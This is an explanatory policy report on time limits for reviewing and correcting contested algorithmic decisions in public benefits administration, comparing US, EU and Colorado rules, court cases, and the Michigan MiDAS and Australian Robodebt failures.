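# Deadlines for Correcting Contested Algorithmic Decisions in Public Administration

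## What a correction deadline is, and which limits are in force

Public bodies use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, holds a licence or pays a penalty. People who think such a decision is wrong can usually ask the body to review it, and in many programmes the law limits how long the body may take. This limit, or correction deadline, is the longest time allowed between an appeal and the decision on it or, in stricter versions, between the appeal and the repair of the mistake. Most limits in current law fall between two weeks and three months. A limit of five business days would be far stricter, which makes it a useful test of what meeting a short deadline requires.

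In an invented example, a woman who has lost her job draws a weekly unemployment benefit. On Monday 1 June 2026, a model that compares claims with employers' payroll files gives her claim a high fraud score because the files show wages under her number. A caseworker sees the score and stops the payment the next day. The wages belong to another worker, whose number differs from hers by one digit. A letter from her former employer confirming her dismissal is already in her file, but the caseworker does not open it. The notice reaches her on Friday. On Monday 8 June, the office receives her reply, in which she says she has not worked since April and asks for someone to review the decision.

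The fraud score is a model suggestion, a term that also covers flags, rankings, recommendations and draft decisions that a system shows to an official. The caseworker's trust in it despite contrary evidence in the file is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Once the woman asks for a review, the stopped payment becomes a contested algorithmic decision, meaning one that a computer system made or materially shaped and that the affected person disputes. Her letter is an appeal, whatever the local statute calls it (commonly an objection, reconsideration or review). It joins the backlog, the appeals that the office has received but not yet decided.

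A reviewer, the official who decides appeals, then takes the file. Depending on the system, the reviewer may be a hearing officer, a colleague of the caseworker or even the same caseworker. On Monday 15 June the reviewer compares the two numbers, cancels the decision and writes down why. This reasoned decision is the adjudication. It also raises the office's reversal rate, the share of decided appeals that end in a change in the appellant's favour.

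The woman still has no money. Someone has to make the correction, which means removing the fraud marker from her record and instructing the payment system to start again. The arrears reach her account on Thursday 18 June. A stay, which pauses the effect of a decision during the appeal, would have kept the payments coming, and only her record would have needed correcting.

Whether the office met a five-business-day limit depends on whether the limit ends at adjudication or at correction. Business days are days on which the office is open, so weekends and public holidays do not count. If counting starts on the day after the appeal arrives, the fifth business day is Monday 15 June. The office adjudicated the appeal that day, which meets the first limit, but made the correction three business days later, which misses the second.

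### Four time limits that are easy to confuse

Appeal systems have separate periods for filing an appeal, acknowledging it, deciding it and making the correction. A correction deadline covers only the last two, but a leaflet or news report may describe any of the four as "the time limit for appeals".

SNAP, the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps, shows how these periods work together. A household has 90 days after a state's action to request a hearing. This deadline applies to the household, so extending it doesn't make the state answer sooner. After receiving the request, the state has 60 days to hold the hearing, reach a decision and notify the household. If the household wins an increase, the state has another 10 days to add it to the household's benefits. The state can therefore, without breaking any rule, take 70 days from the request to provide the benefits it owed.

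Few programmes set a specific deadline for making the correction after a successful appeal. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, requires states to make corrective payments promptly and to backdate them to the date of the incorrect decision, but it sets no time limit more specific than "promptly". An office that publishes only its adjudication times can look quick while people who won their appeals are still waiting for payment.

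Of the four periods, the one for acknowledgement is the easiest to mistake for the deadline for an answer. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave organisations 10 days to confirm receipt of a request for human review and explain how they would handle it. They then had until the 45th day after receipt to complete the review and respond. The draft's timing provision set no separate period for restoring whatever the person had lost.

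The Colorado draft also gave an organisation up to 30 days after an adverse decision to explain it to the person affected. In the invented case, the explanation could have arrived as late as 2 July, a month after the payment stopped, and that month would not have counted towards any of these correction deadlines.

Data protection law uses the word "correction" more narrowly, to mean fixing personal data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that Colorado's law lets people have inaccurate facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Under that right, the woman could make the office fix the payroll number but not the fraud score. Fixing the number does not restart a payment unless someone also makes the decision again.

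### Limits for deciding an appeal

The table compares time limits for adjudication. Its fourth column shows when each limit would expire for an appeal that arrives on 8 June 2026. This is only an illustration, since no single claimant would fall under all of these rules. The Medicaid, SNAP and EU entries follow the texts as they stood in 2025, so anyone relying on them should check for later amendments.

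| Rule | Limit, and what starts it | Whom it binds | Last day for an appeal of 8 June | Version of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment appeals, first level | 60% of decisions within 30 days of the appeal, 80% within 45 | States | 8 July for 60%, 23 July for 80% | July 2026 |
| Medicaid fair hearings | Ordinarily 90 days from the request or, in managed care, from the earlier appeal to the health plan | State Medicaid agencies | 6 September | 2025 |
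| SNAP fair hearings | 60 days from receipt of the request | State SNAP agencies | 7 August | 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 12(3) | One month from receipt of the request, with a possible extension of two months | Public and private bodies that control personal data | 8 July, or 8 September with the extension | 2025 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Two weeks from receipt of the request | Digital labour platforms | 22 June | 2024 |
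| Colorado rules on automated decisions | 45 days from receipt of the request | Organisations that deploy covered systems | 23 July | Adopted November 2026, not yet final |
| Five business days | Five business days from receipt of the appeal | Nobody at present | 15 June | Design target |

The unemployment standard applies to a state's whole caseload, whereas the SNAP and Medicaid limits apply to each case. Under the federal regulation, *Review of State law and criteria for review of State compliance* (eCFR, 1972), a state complies substantially if it issues enough of its decisions on time. A state could leave a fifth of its appellants waiting past the 45th day and still pass, and the percentages set no outer limit on that wait. A claimant whose appeal has taken four months therefore cannot use them to demand an answer. The SNAP and Medicaid limits allow more days but give the individual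 stronger protection.

The US benefit programmes also differ from the Colorado and platform rules in what triggers the right. A SNAP household gets its 60 days whether a model, a clerk or a typing error caused the loss. The Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps for delivery, driving and similar jobs a right to a review of decisions that an automated system has taken or supported. Colorado's law applies where a system's output "materially influences" a decision. Where a limit depends on an automated system's involvement, the office and the claimant may first have to argue about whether the decision was algorithmic enough for the limit to apply.

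Colorado's adopted rules can make that argument hard to sustain. As Staney (2026) describes them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, they presume that a system influenced a decision when it produces a score or recommendation about a person and the organisation looks at it before or during the decision. The caseworker in the invented case looked at the score, so the presumption would apply. An organisation can rebut it with evidence that the official independently reviewed other substantial information, but the unopened letter would make that harder to show.

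Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption in the earlier October draft would apply even when a trained official reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. The objection is fair as a point about causation. For a deadline, however, a presumption that is too narrow is the more serious mistake, because it leaves some people with a wrong decision and no timetable for correcting it. One that is too broad makes an organisation carry out some reviews to a timetable it could otherwise have avoided. A public body can avoid the dispute by attaching its deadline to the programme, as SNAP does, rather than to the technology.

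The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, raises a similar difficulty. Its one-month period covers requests under Article 22, which gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision when it is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. A caseworker stopped the woman's payment, so an office could reply that Article 22 does not apply.

Whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what the caseworker did. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, examines this question under the UK's version of the law. European guidance requires human involvement to be more than token and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a recent Austrian case, the court counted training in independent assessment, routine human scrutiny and record keeping as evidence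 that a process was not solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice had already held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a score can itself be the automated decision if the body receiving it draws strongly on it. An office whose caseworker reads one number and stops a payment therefore has a weak case that the decision was not solely automated, though good training records would give it some support.

People dealing with public authorities have a second route. Shoosmiths notes that anyone can object to processing that an authority carries out as a public interest task, and that the authority must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds. Someone has to look at the matter to answer the objection, but they may examine only the general practice and not the individual decision. In either case, Article 12(3) requires the body to tell the person within a month what action it has taken. This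 is a looser duty than having to finish a reasoned adjudication, and the two-month extension for complex or numerous requests loosens it further.

Colorado's 45-day limit is not yet in force. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the underlying law's effective date, and the office had to adopt rules before then. It adopted them on 19 November 2026, with the 10-day and 45-day periods unchanged, according to Staney, who writes a newsletter for recruiters. The rules are not yet final. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

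It is also unclear whether the rules will bind a benefits office. The law covers decisions about essential government services and public benefits, but that does not establish which bodies must comply. Zweifel-Keegan points out that it applies to nonprofits and has no exemption for small organisations. The August draft defined "deploy" by what an organisation does with a system, so whether state agencies are covered depends on the statute's definition of a deployer. The right to human review also extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable", a phrase that suits a bank or a landlord better than a welfare department. The law firm Seyfarth notes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the proposed rules presumed review to be reasonable where someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. That presumption would help some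 benefit claimants if the law covers the body that refused them.

The Platform Work Directive has the shortest ordinary limit in the table, though it binds companies rather than public administrations. It belongs in the comparison because European legislators wrote it specifically for disputes about automated decisions, and because it sets a time limit for the correction itself as well as for an earlier stage of the process. Companies have two weeks to correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

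### Where five business days sits

Five business days is usually one calendar week. The Platform Work Directive allows two weeks, Colorado allows 45 days, and Medicaid's ordinary limit gives a state almost thirteen weeks.

Much of the gap comes from the kind of review involved. A SNAP or Medicaid fair hearing lets the claimant appear, bring witnesses and question the agency's evidence, and the claimant needs time to prepare. SNAP's regulation requires at least 10 days' written notice of the hearing unless the household asks for less. A state could not just replace the 60 days with five business days, because the notice period alone is longer than that. Checking one mismatched number against a payroll file is a much smaller job, and a one-week limit for it is not unreasonable.

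Some urgent cases have very short limits. In Medicaid managed care, where a private plan arranges a patient's treatment, a state has three working days to decide certain urgent appeals. The period starts only when the state receives the case file from the plan, which has already considered the dispute once. The woman's reviewer had neither an assembled file nor an earlier review to work from.

None of the rules in the table or the AI policies discussed below sets a limit of five business days for an appeal against an automated public decision. Some city or agency may have adopted the figure as an internal service standard. Without a statute or regulation behind it, it is best treated as a design target that a public body could choose, but only after working out the cost.

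Some proposals set short limits. In GovLoop's *Algorithmic Redress*, the consultant Rhonda Farrell suggests that agencies publish service standards for appeals against algorithmic decisions, such as reviewing benefit denials within 10 business days. The figure is an illustration in a blog post, and the post does not estimate the staff required. Ten business days is twice as long as the five-day target and about equal to what the EU now expects of delivery platforms.

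California's five-business-day limit for health plans governs their first decision on a treatment request, so it is not a precedent for a deadline to correct contested decisions. Under the state's Health and Safety Code, in the version in force in January 2025, a plan has five business days to decide a doctor's ordinary request to authorise treatment, counted from the day it has the information it reasonably needs. Since that month, the same section of the code has also restricted the use of AI in such decisions. A patient who disputes a refusal files a grievance. The plan ordinarily has 30 days to resolve it, so any precedent here is for giving the appeal considerably longer than the original decision.

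The reaction to Colorado's drafts gives some idea of how organisations might react to a one-week limit. The drafts would have given an organisation that did not hold the relevant personal data 15 days to list every third party that did. Crenshaw asked the state to allow 45 days. A business lobby has an obvious interest in longer deadlines, and tracing data is a different task from judging an appeal, but the two tasks can overlap. When an agency buys its model from one company and its payroll data from another, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether a record is wrong until an outside supplier answers.

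### Rules that require "timely" review without a number

Government policies on AI tend not to set a numerical deadline for corrections. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs federal agencies' use of AI. For high-impact uses, agencies must give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects, "when appropriate", but the memorandum does not define "timely" in days. An agency that answers in a week and one that answers in five months could both claim to comply, and an outsider would struggle to prove either wrong.

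Australia's guidance for government agencies is similar. Its page on *Contestability* recommends a "timely opportunity to challenge" administrative action that an AI system has materially influenced and that has a legal or significant effect on someone. Influence includes merely recommending a decision to an official, so the guidance would cover the fraud score. Read strictly, though, "timely" applies only to the opportunity to challenge, so an agency could open its appeal channel at once, decide the appeals slowly, and still comply with the wording.

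The 2023 text of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required federal departments to tell clients what options they had for challenging a decision, but it set no deadline for deciding the challenge. In the UK, the law firm Shoosmiths advises councils that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent", but it doesn't give a time limit either.

This restraint is reasonable, because a general AI policy covers tax assessments, visas, disability benefits and fishing permits, and no single deadline would suit them all. Each programme's law often sets its own appeal period already, and *Contestability* tells agencies that using AI should not limit people's ordinary review rights. A vague AI policy does little harm unless the programme has no firm deadline of its own. In that case "timely" is the only standard available, and nobody can count how often an agency breaches it.

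The US unemployment regulation combines a general duty with measurable figures. Its first paragraph requires hearings and decisions with "the greatest promptness that is administratively feasible", which on its own is no more measurable than "timely". The next paragraph supplies the 30-day and 45-day percentages, and according to the eCFR text, the figures come from states' regular reports to the federal government. A government could keep the general duty in its AI policy and have each programme publish a number under it.

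## Why public bodies limit the time for an appeal

A fixed time limit gives claimants a deadline they can hold an office to, but it also takes staff time, so a public body needs a reason to set one. The simplest reason is that a person whose benefit has been wrongly stopped loses more with each day of waiting.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people appeal after an office stops their $400 weekly benefit, and 300 of them turn out to be entitled to it. If every appeal takes one week, the office withholds $120,000 from those 300 people. If every appeal takes 45 days, it withholds about $771,000, or roughly $2,570 from each of them. Each additional day adds about $17,000.

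These sums assume that nobody receives a stay and that payments resume as soon as the reviewer decides. They measure delayed money, since the office will eventually pay the arrears. The total therefore overstates the harm to people with savings, but it may understate the harm to people without them, because paying the arrears does not reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

One New York welfare recipient lost her benefits in the 1960s after her landlady wrongly reported that the recipient's husband visited every night. She asked for a hearing and waited four months. During that time, according to the law review comment *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits* (1969), she and her four small children lost their apartment because she could not pay the rent. They moved in with her sister, who had nine children, and the woman's children lost weight and fell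 ill for lack of food.

She joined a lawsuit that ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Justice William Brennan wrote in the ruling that people cut off from welfare have to concentrate on getting through the day, which makes them less able to fight the bureaucracy. Some of them give up, and the reversal rate leaves them out because it covers only decided appeals.

Evidence also gets weaker with time. Employers close, and payroll clerks forget conversations. A supplier may also update its model, and a reviewer may then be unable to reproduce the score unless the agency has kept the old version and the data that went into it.

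The last reason for a limit is to protect people other than the appellant. A model applies the same rule to everyone, so a mistake in one file is probably repeated in others. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly stops 40 payments a week. If the first appeal exposes the fault after one week, 40 more people will have lost their payments, compared with about 257 if it takes 45 days. This assumes that the reviewer can trace the error to its cause, and one appeal may not be enough for that. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court justice, noted in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that bias in an opaque system can be very hard to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to appear.

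### Slow correction in Michigan and Australia

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that could accuse claimants of fraud without a caseworker's involvement. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 40,000 people were accused, with an error rate of 93%. That rate comes from the state's first review, which covered about 22,000 cases. By August 2017 the agency had checked about 40,000 findings made by the system alone and reversed about 85% of them. It also reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. Some of the accused faced fines as high as $100,000, according to *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024).

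The state stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 but did not disclose the error rate until December 2016, more than three years after the system started. By August 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement to compensate for the wider damage.

A short correction deadline would have helped only some of these people. The agency sent many notices to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking, and claimants who did not know they had been accused could not appeal.

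In Australia, appeals exposed a faulty rule, but the government kept using it. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, officials took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's fortnights. If the averages were higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the government demanded money back. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned wages all year.

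In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling but kept averaging other people's incomes. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt raised this way was invalid, and it began paying refunds in July 2020, about five years after the scheme started. When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in June 2021, he said the government had wrongly asserted debts against about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from them.

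No appeal deadline could have shortened the 32 months between Carney's ruling and the government's concession. A quick ruling ends the wait for the person who appealed, but it ends a faulty rule only if the agency must also look for everyone else the rule has affected. Unless the law adds that duty, ending faulty rules sooner is a weaker reason for a short limit than lost income.

### What US courts have required

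New York already had time limits when the welfare recipients sued. After a payment stopped, the state was supposed to hold a hearing within 10 working days of the request and decide within another 12. The officials conceded before the U.S. Supreme Court that they did not meet these limits.

The justices required a hearing before payments stopped, but did not order officials to meet the 22-day limit. They reasoned that ending welfare during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city had argued that stopping payments at once saved public money and staff time. Brennan answered that holding the earlier hearings promptly could avoid much of the extra cost.

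Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend this protection to disability insurance. A state agency had decided that George Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the Court held that the government could stop his payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The justices weighed three factors, which US courts still use to decide how much process a person is due: the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. All three bear on how long an appeal may take.

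The private interest gets stronger as the wait gets longer. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the government admitted that more than a year passed between stopping payments and issuing a decision after a hearing, and the Court accepted that the hardship might be significant. It still rated a disabled worker's need below that of a welfare recipient, because disability insurance has no means test and other aid might be available. Justice Brennan, in dissent, called this speculative and noted that Eldridge's lender had foreclosed on his home and creditors had taken the furniture, leaving the family to sleep in one bed.

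The risk of error determines how much of the waiting is wrongful. Here one party cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among people who pursued their appeals to a hearing. The other calculated an overall rate of 3.3%, after excluding mistakes that the agency had corrected at an earlier stage, called reconsideration. About three quarters of all reversals happened at that stage, where the median wait was two months, so most people who eventually won had not waited a year. An agency choosing a deadline for appeals against a fraud score needs the same breakdown by stage, because a short limit does the most good where most mistakes are corrected.

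Whether the government benefits from a quick or slow review depends on whether payments continue during the appeal. If they do, each extra day costs public money when the claimant turns out to be ineligible. If payments have stopped, a quick review takes staff time, while a slow one does the office little harm. The office then has the least reason to hurry when the claimant's need is greatest, which is a good argument for not letting it set the time limit case by case.

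These factors leave some things out. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the Court for concentrating on questions of technique at the expense of value. If a deadline were based only on the money at stake, a person falsely accused of fraud over $50 would wait a very long time, though the accusation may matter to them far more than the money.

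The U.S. Supreme Court had considered slow appeals over unemployment benefits a year before Eldridge's case, in *Fusari v. Steinberg* (1975). Of 461 appeals filed in Connecticut in December 1972, about 90% took more than 100 days, and the average was over 126 days. In the periods the trial court examined, between a fifth and a quarter of appealed refusals were reversed. The justices described the speed of review as "a significant factor in assessing the sufficiency of the entire process". They did not decide whether Connecticut's delays were unconstitutional, because the state had since rewritten its appeal system.

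Federal regulators now require states to decide 60% of unemployment appeals within 30 days. *Nature and purpose of the standard* (2025), a copy of the regulation from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, describes the federal standard as a response to *California Department of Human Resources v. Java* (1971) and to other courts' concern about late payments. In *Java*, the U.S. Supreme Court barred California from withholding benefits from people it had already found eligible merely because their former employer appealed. In 1973, Connecticut, the slowest state, decided 5.3% of its appeals within 30 days.

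US constitutional law therefore gives a claimant an argument against a very long delay, but it does not require an answer within five business days, and the Supreme Court has accepted a system that took more than a year. A one-week limit would have to come from a legislature or an agency.

### The European duty to decide within a reasonable time

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also sets no fixed time limit, but it states the duty more directly. It entitles people to a hearing "within a reasonable time" in disputes over their civil rights, which cover most welfare benefits. The duty falls on the courts, but under the case law collected in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), the period may include an administrative appeal that the person had to complete before going to court.

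The period also continues after judgment, until the right that the person claimed takes effect. In the invented case of the mismatched payroll number, the period would end at the correction, three days after the adjudication. A state cannot excuse delays just by citing a shortage of staff, since its obligation to organise its courts may include giving them more resources when delays become unreasonable.

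Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2016) gives everyone a right to have the EU's institutions handle their affairs within a reasonable time. It covers only those institutions, so a claimant cannot simply invoke it against a national benefits office. The European Ombudsman's *Decision 2275/2024/PB* also describes the duty to act within a reasonable time as a general principle of EU law. The case involved an allegation of psychological harassment, and the Ombudsman held that the institution had to respond quickly because the allegation was so serious.

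A duty of this kind can adapt to each case, unlike a fixed deadline. But a claimant can usually prove a breach only after a long wait, and often only by starting another case. With a five-business-day limit, she knows on the sixth business day that the office is late.

### The case against short limits

A short time limit for deciding an appeal can hurt the people who most need a quick decision. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that gave the federal bank regulator up to 90 days to decide whether an indicted bank president should stay suspended. The Court considered how much the delay would harm him, the government's reason for the delay and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake. It upheld the law, partly because a suspended banker also has an interest in avoiding "excessive haste". An agency that is still in doubt when its time runs out may well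 leave the suspension in place.

The same can happen in a benefits office. If the file is still incomplete on the fifth day, when the reviewer has to decide, upholding the original decision is the easiest course to defend because a caseworker has already approved it and the model's score supports it. The office can then meet its deadline by rejecting an appeal that the claimant would have won if the review had taken three weeks.

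In the invented example, cutting the wait from 45 days to one week spares the 300 entitled people about $651,000 in delayed payments. Suppose each is due 20 weeks of benefit, worth $8,000, and hurried reviewers wrongly turn some of them down for good. After 82 wrong refusals, the losses exceed the gain. That count overstates the benefit of the short limit, because it treats a delayed dollar as equal to one that never arrives. If the delay does only a quarter as much harm as a permanent loss, 21 wrong refusals are enough, or 7% of the 300. A one-week limit is unlikely to cause that many additional mistakes when reviewers only have to compare two payroll numbers, but it easily could when they have to decide whether someone's back injury prevents them from working.

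Medical cases often need evidence that does not yet exist. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that doctors did new examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases in Eldridge's programme in the 1973 fiscal year. Few claimants could get an appointment and a written report within five business days.

Disputes about the model itself can be just as slow. Sales warns that people who challenge automated systems in the UK courts will have to gather hard-to-obtain technical details and brief experts on them within the short time allowed for bringing a case. A claimant given a week to find out why a model had given her a high score would face a similar problem.

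Appeal deadlines also affect people who have not appealed. Martin and colleagues report that before the COVID-19 pandemic, 97% of US unemployment applicants who qualified received their first payment on time. The share fell below 60% when claims surged. At the peak, state agencies received up to 33 times their normal volume of claims, according to Ho and colleagues. One state thought it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%.

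If the law had given appeals five business days during that surge and set no firm limit for first applications, managers would have had a strong reason to move experienced staff to appeals. New applicants, many with no income, would have waited longer so that earlier applicants could get a second decision sooner. In his dissent in *Goldberg*, Justice Hugo Black similarly predicted that governments would take longer to start payments if they could not easily stop them. The majority in Eldridge's case also worried that deserving claimants might end up bearing the cost of protecting undeserving ones.

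### Fitting the limit to the risk

Martin and colleagues draw on the Eldridge ruling to argue against the many proposals that would attach a fixed set of safeguards to any government AI system that meaningfully influences a decision. They say the systems within a single benefits office vary too much in risk to be treated alike. Software that turns a scanned letter into text carries little risk. A tool that summarises documents carries somewhat more, one that flags claims as fraudulent more again, and a system that decides claims alone carries the most. Requiring the same safeguards for all of them may lead an office to abandon harmless improvements. If many claimants opted out of even the simplest tools, the office would have to run two systems side by side, and everyone's review could slow down.

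The paper's argument concerns safeguards such as opt-outs and public consultation, and it does not discuss how many days an appeal should take. Still, the argument extends fairly well to deadlines. There is a good case for a deadline of five business days when an agency has stopped a subsistence payment and the factual dispute is simple. Disputes over a medical assessment, or over a licence whose return might endanger the public, need longer. The argument can also justify stricter rules. The paper accepts that heavy safeguards may suit autonomous systems such as Michigan's, so an agency could not use it to defend a slow appeal against an automatic accusation of fraud.

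Sorting appeals one by one to find the complex ones takes staff time, and an office may be tempted to call every awkward case complex. In another part of the Eldridge ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court said that procedures should reflect the risk of error in the general run of cases, not in rare exceptions. For deadlines, that suggests one limit for each type of decision, with an extension only when the reviewer records what evidence is missing. This would keep most of the certainty of a fixed limit without forcing the reviewer to guess on the fifth day.

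### Whether a stay makes a short deadline unnecessary

A stay seems to avoid the whole problem, because the claimant can still pay her rent while the reviewer takes as long as the evidence requires. In the invented example, a stay would prevent any money from being withheld from the 300 people, which even a one-week deadline cannot do.

If the office pays all 1,000 appellants while they wait, the 700 who turn out to be ineligible receive $280,000 during a one-week appeal and $1.8 million during a 45-day appeal. The office may have a right to recover the money, but the justices in both the welfare and the disability cases doubted that it would recover much. In Eldridge's case, the U.S. Supreme Court also expected that most people would appeal if doing so kept their benefits coming. More appeals would lengthen the backlog, which would make every stay more expensive.

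A long stay also increases the debt a claimant may owe if she loses, from $400 after a week to about $2,570 after 45 days. Someone who is entitled to the benefit but unsure of winning might refuse the stay for fear of that debt. A short deadline makes the stay safer for the claimant and cheaper for the public body, so the two protections work better together than either does alone.

In some cases a stay is unavailable or unwise. Congress wanted indicted bankers kept away from depositors' money, and a stay would have put them back in charge during the appeal. Staying the suspension of a dangerous driver's licence would similarly let the driver back on the road. A stay also doesn't help a person whose first application for benefits is refused, because she has no existing payment to continue during the appeal.

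## How the clock runs from appeal to decision

Suppose a man whose housing benefit has stopped emails an appeal at six in the evening on Friday 18 December 2026, an hour after the office closes. The office has five business days to decide it. Under a common counting rule, an appeal that arrives after closing counts as received on the next business day, and day one is the business day after that. This appeal therefore counts as received on Monday 21 December, and Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are days one to three. Friday is Christmas Day, so day four is Monday 28 December and day five is Tuesday 29 December. If the office answers that Tuesday, it meets the limit, and the man has waited 11 calendar days.

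Other counting rules would give him a very different wait. The table below uses the same appeal and the same number, five, with public holidays on 25 December and 1 January.

| Counting rule | Last day | Days after he sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Five calendar days | Wednesday 23 December | 5 |
| Five business days, with receipt on Friday evening | Monday 28 December | 10 |
| Five business days, with receipt on Monday | Tuesday 29 December | 11 |
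| Five business days from when the office declares the appeal complete, on 23 December | Thursday 31 December | 13 |
| Receipt on Monday, in an office that closes from 25 December to 1 January | Tuesday 5 January | 18 |
| Receipt on Monday, plus one extension of five business days | Wednesday 6 January | 19 |
| Receipt on Monday, with a pause from the close of 23 December until a document arrives on 4 January | Thursday 7 January | 20 |

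The longest of these waits is four times the shortest, so the number in a rule means little without the counting method.

If a business day is any day on which the office is open, the office can extend its own deadline by closing. A law can prevent this by counting every weekday that is not on a published list of public holidays. The due date then depends on which list the law uses. Boxing Day falls on a Saturday in 2026, and in England Monday 28 December is a holiday in its place, so the man's appeal would fall due on 30 December.

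Counting in calendar days avoids these arguments but works badly for very short deadlines. With a limit of five calendar days, the decision on an appeal sent on the evening of Wednesday 23 December would be due on Monday 28 December, leaving the office only two working days.

Colorado's rules on automated decisions cover most parts of such a clock in one document. Staney reports that the adopted text sets the 10-day and 45-day periods and bans AI assistance in the review. The details below about notices, identity checks, stays and reviewers come from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft. The department issued another draft in October before settling the final text, so the adopted wording on those points may differ.

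The August draft set deadlines in hours, business days and calendar days. An organisation had 24 hours to send instructions to someone who asked for them by phone or post, ten business days to answer an emailed question about the system, and 45 calendar days to finish a review. In the adopted text, Staney gives 15 calendar days to answer questions about the system. That is normally one day longer than ten business days, but it is three days shorter for an email received on 18 December, because 15 calendar days end on 2 January and ten business days end on 5 January.

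### What starts the clock

People who dispute a decision often do not use the word "appeal". Many just send whatever they think is missing. Under Colorado's August draft, that might not have obliged the organisation to respond. If a decision rested on incomplete information, the notice had to say what was missing, but the organisation did not have to accept the missing item "unless and until" the person asked for human review. A claimant who sent a payslip without asking for review could have waited indefinitely for an answer. A benefits office would do better to treat any message that disputes a decision, or supplies evidence against it, as an appeal.

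People cannot appeal a decision they have not heard about, so the notice matters as much as the appeal form. The draft treated a notice as given once the organisation sent it to the person's last known address. It also required the organisation to send the notice through two channels, such as email and post, where it had both. A second channel would have helped some of the Michigan claimants whose fraud notices went to online accounts they no longer checked.

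Delays before the appeal can be far longer than the appeal itself. Suppose the woman in the invented payroll case had received a notice that did not identify the wages in dispute. Under the August draft, the organisation had 30 days to send the notice, 45 days to hand over the personal data behind the decision, 45 days to respond to a request to correct it, and 45 days to complete a human review. If she made each request on the day she received the previous answer, the organisation could have met every limit and still finished the review as late as 14 November, 165 days after her payment stopped on 2 June.

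The draft let people use the same channel for all three requests, so she could have made them at once, but she could hardly ask the office to correct a payroll number she had never seen. The draft's rules on notices would prevent much of this delay if organisations followed them. If a score was a principal reason for the decision, the notice had to disclose the score and identify the personal data that produced it.

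Some clocks start only when the appeal is complete. California's five-business-day limit for health plans, for example, runs from the day the plan has the information it reasonably needs. This keeps reviewers from having to decide without enough information, but it also lets the office delay the start by asking for one document, waiting, and then asking for another. Claimants can't tell from the published limit when the five days began.

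A fairer test would require only what the office needs to find the case, namely the person's name, the disputed decision and some indication that the person disagrees. Missing evidence can justify an extension later, once a date is on record and someone has to explain the delay.

The office must also know that the appeal came from the right person. Colorado's August draft let an organisation refuse a request if it could not confirm the person's identity by reasonable means. An organisation that refused had to tell the person and explain how to fix the problem. It could not charge for the check, so if it demanded a notarised statement, it had to pay for the notary. A benefits office that already pays someone each week should rarely need new identity documents, and it can compare the appeal with the contact details on file the same day.

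Confirming receipt of an appeal should not change when the clock starts. In Colorado, the 45 days run from the request, so an organisation that takes all 10 days to confirm receipt has 35 left to answer. If the clock started at confirmation, the person could wait 55 days. A confirmation that can take 10 days would be useless alongside a five-business-day limit for deciding the appeal. If the December email counts as received on Monday 21 December, the organisation could confirm receipt as late as Thursday 31 December, two days after its decision was due. An automatic reply stating the date of receipt and the date the decision is due would serve the claimant better.

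### Pauses and extensions

The August draft's timing provision did not allow the deadline for a human review to be paused or extended. This is workable with a 45-day limit, which leaves time to wait for a letter. With a five-day limit there is no time to wait, so a reviewer who cannot extend it may reject an appeal just because the file is incomplete.

An extension is safer than a pause because it has an end date. A pause lasts until some event happens, and the office may have little reason to speed that up. In the December example, one missing document delays the decision from 29 December to 7 January, and the man cannot know in advance how long he will wait. With an extension of five business days, he knows on 29 December that the new deadline is 6 January.

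Whether the clock stops should also depend on who caused the delay. If the claimant asks for another week to see a doctor, it is reasonable to give her the week and not count it against the office. If the office is waiting for its software supplier, the clock should keep running, because the office chose the supplier and could have written a response time into the contract. The claimant had no say in either.

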